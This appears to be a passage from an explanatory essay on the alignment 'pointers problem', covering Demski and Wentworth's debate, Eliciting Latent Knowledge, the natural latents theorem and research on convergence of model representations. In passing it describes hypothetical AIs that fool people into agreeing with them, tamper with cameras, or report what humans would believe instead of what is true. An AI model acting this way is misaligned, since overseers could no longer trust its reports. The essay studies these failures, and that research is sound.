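In his later post, Demski separated several problems that people had been discussing under one name. One of them, giving a system a small amount of information that makes it try to learn human values, is close to the first-translation problem. He thought Wentworth had mainly described another, the mismatch between ontologies, which he illustrated with depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand all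 of those problems and their connections but have no variable for depression, while the people who want to be rid of depression can't follow the AI's more detailed account.

The AI shouldn't just convince people that they are cured of depression, and it would do poor work if it fell back on their cruder model. Demski thought that translating between the two ontologies was "close but not quite right". There may be no good translation, and in that case he wanted the AI to fail gracefully rather than use the least bad one. He also saw little reason for the people being helped to want a translation as such. They need to believe that the AI's estimate of how depressed someone is follows the truth as they conceive of it. They might come to trust that estimate more than their own, as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's. An AI that aimed only to agree with their estimates could do so by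 fooling them.

Demski therefore proposed that AIs maximize human values according to models that, judged by human beliefs, track what people care about. Wentworth liked this formulation and had come to a similar idea himself.

Demski also gave a harder version of the ghost case. Suppose people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these please the ghosts of their ancestors, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep their values and drop the explanation. They could give up the values they had justified by the ghosts and keep only things like pleasure and beauty. Or they could try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. An AI might correctly predict which they would do, but they might distrust their own first reaction and want help thinking it over.

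A commenter replied that few of a person's values take ghosts as an input, so most people would go on protecting their families. That seems right about most people, and it suggests that values are more stable than the explanations people give for them. The reply doesn't help when someone cares about the hidden condition itself, as with depression or happiness.

Wentworth still thought a general method for matching concepts between world models probably existed, as long as it could report that a concept had no match instead of returning a wrong one. He agreed that nobody had an obviously correct way to handle concepts without a match. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how often this would happen. Wentworth expected it to be fairly rare if natural abstraction works as he thinks it does.

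### Having the concept is not enough

Another commenter wondered whether the problem would solve itself, since an AGI will probably understand very well what people mean by their words, and people could then pick out the right variables in its world model by describing them in English. Wentworth replied that even if the variables exist, people still need a way to point to them when they train or instruct the AI. For example, developers might train an AI to maximize how often someone presses a button, and that person might promise to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI could understand the request and still supply a design whose harmful side effects come to light only afterwards.

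The commenter preferred to call this a problem of motivation. A person could talk to an alien until they both understood human happiness the same way, and the alien still might not care about it. The commenter added that what counts as a pointer depends on the listener. A clear sentence would do for an alien that obeys commands, while another alien might need rewards or brain surgery. Wentworth answered that each of these methods has to pick out the thing people want and nothing else. The sentence has to cover whatever the alien wouldn't guess, the rewards have to go to the right behaviour, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. He used "the pointers problem" to mean only this task of specifying what people want. Getting the AI to follow the specification is a further problem.

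This distinction shows a limit on what fluent language can achieve. An AI that already has all three concepts from the smile example only needs to be told that forced smiles don't count. But someone has to think of telling it, or get the AI to mention the implants unprompted.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied how to get an AI to volunteer such things. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions leading to futures that look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model "knows" about the tampering in the sense that it uses this fact to predict the images. The problem is how to train a system to report what the model knows.

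The natural approach is to train a reporter, a model that answers questions about the prediction model's internal state, using questions whose answers people are confident of. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the relevant information in the prediction model's internal state and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. If someone with a hidden implant looks happy on camera but isn't, the direct translator would report that the person isn't happy, while the human simulator would report that they are.

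The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. Where the cameras fool people, the labels are wrong and favour the human simulator. Better instruments would let people label more cases correctly, but a human simulator can learn to predict what people with those instruments would conclude.

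## When do two minds share concepts that can be translated?

A reporter can translate honestly only if the prediction model contains something that matches the human concept. Wentworth expected such matches to be common because he thinks many human concepts are natural abstractions, meaning concepts that the structure of the world would lead many different minds to form. He had suggested this to Byrnes. *Alignment By Default*, posted in August 2020, sets out the reasoning and uses it to estimate the chance that AI would turn out aligned without any special theory.

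### Why minds end up with "tree"

For Wentworth, a concept is a natural abstraction if it summarizes everything about a thing that matters far away, and if it doesn't depend much on what exactly counts as "far". An oak, for example, holds a vast amount of detail, down to the position of every molecule and the pattern of its bark, but hardly any of this helps to predict things far away. In principle each molecule affects a walker across the valley, but the air molecules in between, whose positions nobody knows, add too much noise for the effect to be detected. Only a short summary, such as the oak's height and species, is still useful at that distance, and part of it also gives the walker information about other oaks.

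Systems with limited computing power need such summaries. As evidence that these systems learn them, Wentworth cited a variety of neural networks trained for prediction in which a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons responds to trees.

Wentworth thought "human" was natural in the same way, and that humans have values much as trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would represent human values in some simple, identifiable way. The AI would still have to act on that representation. He hoped that when developers trained it further on data about what people want, which is always an imperfect proxy, it would fit the data by reusing the model of human values it already had. The data would have to be good enough to lead the AI to that model, but too noisy for it to work out how people had collected the data and aim at the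 collection process instead. He wasn't sure any data would meet both requirements, and he gave this step a 10–20% chance of working.

Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that, because the aligned AI would then have to align its successors.

Wentworth later explained that the 70% was his probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure about human values, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The original post says "human values", so his explanation also narrowed the claim. The difference matters because an AI could have clear concepts of cats, hunger and comfort without any concept of how the owner would weigh the cat's comfort against its health.

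### A guarantee for two agents

Wentworth and David Lorell later replaced the loose idea of "far away" with exact conditions in *Natural Latents* (2025). In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they may disagree about other things. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, Λ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

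Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation. For someone who knows the latent, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

If you roll a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help you guess the later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Once you know the bias, the early rolls don't help any further, so the bias mediates between the early and late rolls.

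The other condition, redundancy, requires that either part alone is enough to determine the latent:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant in this sense if every small patch of a photograph of the bicycle shows it. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one, since every sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and two well-separated chunks share almost no other information.

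Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, exactly when Alice's latent is natural.

A small example shows why. Take three independent fair coin flips, *T*, *a* and *b*, each recorded as 0 or 1. Let *X*₁ = (*T*, *a*) and *X*₂ = (*T*, *b*), so the two parts share only *T*. *T* is a natural latent because each part contains it, and someone who knows *T* learns nothing about *b* from *a*.

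| Bob's latent | Does it mediate? | Can Alice recover *T* from it? | Can she recover (*T*, *a*) from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | yes | yes | no |
| (*T*, *a*) | yes | yes | yes |
| (*T*, *b*) | yes | yes | no |
| *a* | no, so Bob may not use it | no | no |

Bob's latent always reveals *T*. Suppose that, given some value of his latent, Bob assigns probability *p* to *T* = 1. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so the probability that *X*₁ contains a 1 for *T* while *X*₂ contains a 0 is *p*(1 − *p*). But both parts always contain the same *T*, so this probability must be zero. Therefore *p* is either 0 or 1, and Bob knows *T* in both cases.

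Redundancy is necessary because Bob may always use *X*₁ itself as his latent. *X*₁ mediates trivially, since once it is known, *X*₂ gives no further information about it. The same holds for *X*₂ with the roles reversed. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, she must be able to compute her latent from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone. If she uses (*T*, *a*) and Bob uses (*T*, *b*), he predicts the two parts exactly as well as she does, but nobody could work out *a* from his latent.

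Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version, with errors measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. In their worked example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, while the majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first. On average, a person who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03, so roughly 6% of coins are too close to fair to predict their majority, and each of those contributes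 about one bit.

The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. So if Bob's model contains the bias, he can recover Alice's "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" with very little doubt. Alice can't recover the bias from her concept, since "mostly heads" covers both a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and one that lands heads 95% of the time. Translation in both directions is guaranteed only when both agents use natural latents, though it can happen to work with other latents, as it would if Alice and Bob both used (*T*, *a*) in the earlier example.

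### Where the guarantee stops

A useful natural latent may not exist. Suppose *X*₁ is a fair coin flip and *X*₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The two parts are correlated, but only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, and a constant accounts for none of the correlation. Using *X*₁ as the latent gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, almost half the information it contains. Exact natural latents exist only where some quantity is always equal in both parts and accounts for all of the correlation between them.

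The assumption that Alice and Bob agree about the observables is also strong if Bob is an AI that predicts much better than people do. Alice's concepts can sometimes be translated even if they disagree. If Bob has noticed that *a* and *b* are always equal and Alice has not, his latent still reveals *T*, along with something she hasn't thought of. But if he has noticed that the two copies of *T* sometimes differ, her concept may have no exact counterpart in his better model, much like "depression" in Demski's example.

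Natural latents also don't come with labels. Alice and Bob have to divide what they see into the same two parts and then work out which word refers to which latent, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge is hard. The way babies learn words suggests that this can be manageable. They learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it.

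### Do trained models converge?

The theorem doesn't show that minds will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell expect two pressures to favour them. Any other mediating latent contains at least as much information as a natural one, so a system that can pass on only a little information should tend to use the natural one. A natural latent also captures everything the parts hold redundantly, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice.

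In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), in tests on several kinds of model, representations became more alike as models became more capable, which supported the hypothesis.

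Some of that similarity came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling which item in one model is matched with which item in the other. The convergence then largely disappeared for measures of the overall arrangement of items, but it remained for measures of which items are nearest neighbours, even between models of different kinds of data. Two models may both place "oak" near "elm" and "birch", but at different distances. This contrast between the measures is hard to interpret because, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out, they differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

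Partial agreement can be enough for translation. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a method for translating between text encoders, which are models that turn a text into a list of numbers. The method learns an adapter for each encoder and a shared space in which the two encoders' representations of the same text nearly match. Training doesn't require any text that both encoders have processed.

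The researchers tested vec2vec on 65,536 texts in batches of 8,192. For one pair of encoders, the translation was closest to the right text 99% of the time, and the right text's average rank was 1.19. A naive baseline ranked the right text about 4,169th on average, no better than chance. A stronger baseline, which matches the two collections of points with the least total mismatch, almost never found the right text, even though its cosine similarity was 0.70, not far below vec2vec's 0.80. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.) A translation can therefore have a fairly high cosine similarity and still be useless for identifying the text it came from.

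Vec2vec looks like progress on Christiano's question about Klingon because it works without a dictionary. But it translates between two encoders of human text, and its test texts came from the same collection as its training texts. Someone translating Klingon can't assume that Klingons write about the same things as people.

A critic of the convergence hypotheses has made a broader version of this point. We should expect models that learn from human photographs and writing to share concepts, because people chose what to photograph and write about. A model trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics might form concepts with no human counterpart. The overlap would then result from how developers train AI today, and it could shrink if they changed their methods. This is a good reason not to treat convergence as proof that the world has one natural set of concepts. It is a weaker objection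 to the practical hope of translation, since an AI that has to deal with people will need some data about them.

### Gaps in the theory

Even similar training doesn't guarantee similar concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, cites experiments in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the data in the same order, learned different representations of the same mathematical tasks. The review also found several gaps in the theory at the time.

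The theorems describe what information a concept carries, but not how a mind stores it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the output contains all the information in the input. Alice's concept might likewise be a function of Bob's that nobody could ever compute. Wentworth agreed that the theorems were missing this and said it had become his main topic.

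One objection is that natural abstractions depend on how one chooses to describe a system. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some point. You can tell from either particle's position which side both are on, so that information is redundant. If you instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, the redundancy is gone. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours dividing the world into local patches, and that nobody would naturally use variables that combine five patches far from one another. One of the reviewers answered that physicists do find midpoints and distances a very reasonable description. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the agents already agree on how to divide the system into parts.

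The 2025 theorem does better on another complaint, that the earlier theorems relied on infinite limits, but how fast a gear turns matters only to someone nearby and not to anyone in another galaxy. Another researcher, who shared Wentworth's goal but was unimpressed by his mathematics, questioned him for many hours and objected that we learn nothing about windows from a theorem about infinitely many variables, because there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The new theorem needs only two observables and quantifies the error, so it largely answers both objections.

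Jenner and colleagues also found it worrying that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test natural abstraction. Wentworth had run simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. He said he cared more about finding the right answers quickly than about producing results that were easy to defend. He also said that, for the details he was still unsure of, it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. The problems with similarity scores partly support that last claim. Still, other people have done the best tests so far, and none of those described here checks whether the concepts that models share are natural latents.

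In *The Plan* (2025), a yearly update on his research, Wentworth calls natural latents a "major foothold" but says his main effort has moved on to finding the next one. Natural latents identify which information has to travel between parts of the world, but not how best to represent it. They may pick out the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as the energy and volume of a gas, without giving the law that connects them. They also don't show how to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level description.

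Wentworth considers it even less settled how a trained network stores the structure of its environment. He wants to work this out without knowing the structure in advance, so that researchers could look inside a network and learn from it which abstractions are natural. One commenter doubted that there was a single theory to find, and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy.

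### Love, humour and "easy to understand"

Another commenter under *The Plan* accepted natural abstractions but made an exception for concepts that depend on a mind's architecture. "Love" and "humour" may be natural for humans and much less so for AIs. How people's values change on reflection may also depend on how human minds work, so an AI with today's human concepts might still extend them differently.

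Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, had raised a similar objection. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that they disagreed mainly about natural abstraction, and that Yudkowsky expected AIs to have alien concepts "at least in the places which matter". If so, Wentworth wrote, people couldn't even give a powerful AI faithful instructions, and a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable. He gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right.

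Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than Wentworth's summary of his view. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and the least in reflective concepts, which depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. He considered both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

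About a year and a half later, Wentworth answered that an AI obviously wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way a person does, but that it might well need the concept to predict people. Humans could then use the concept as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it. He added that he would first want a powerful AI to do hard science and engineering, which shouldn't require many reflective concepts. He also suggested that corrigibility may not be reflective after all.

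This answer is reasonable for ordinary cases, since someone with no sense of humour can still learn which jokes make other people laugh. It is weaker for situations that no human has judged, because the AI has to extend the concept by itself. A concept learned only to predict people's reactions may diverge from what they care about, like the human simulator's idea of happiness.

A commenter in the same discussion, under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, doubted natural abstraction for a different reason. The commenter argued that the human ontology has some prediction error, and that an AI may need a very different ontology to get far less error. Such an AI could still understand people perfectly well, in the sense that it could model their flawed ontology. Wentworth's own extreme example is an AI that simulates everything with quantum fields. It could hold a conversation without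 using any human concepts, by calculating which sounds from its loudspeaker would lead to its intended outcome. He doesn't expect real AIs to work like this.

Yudkowsky suspected that more of their disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even when its ontology can represent what they want. Wentworth doubted that they differed much on this, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either. He hopes instead that researchers will find the right concept inside an AI and redirect the AI's search process towards it.
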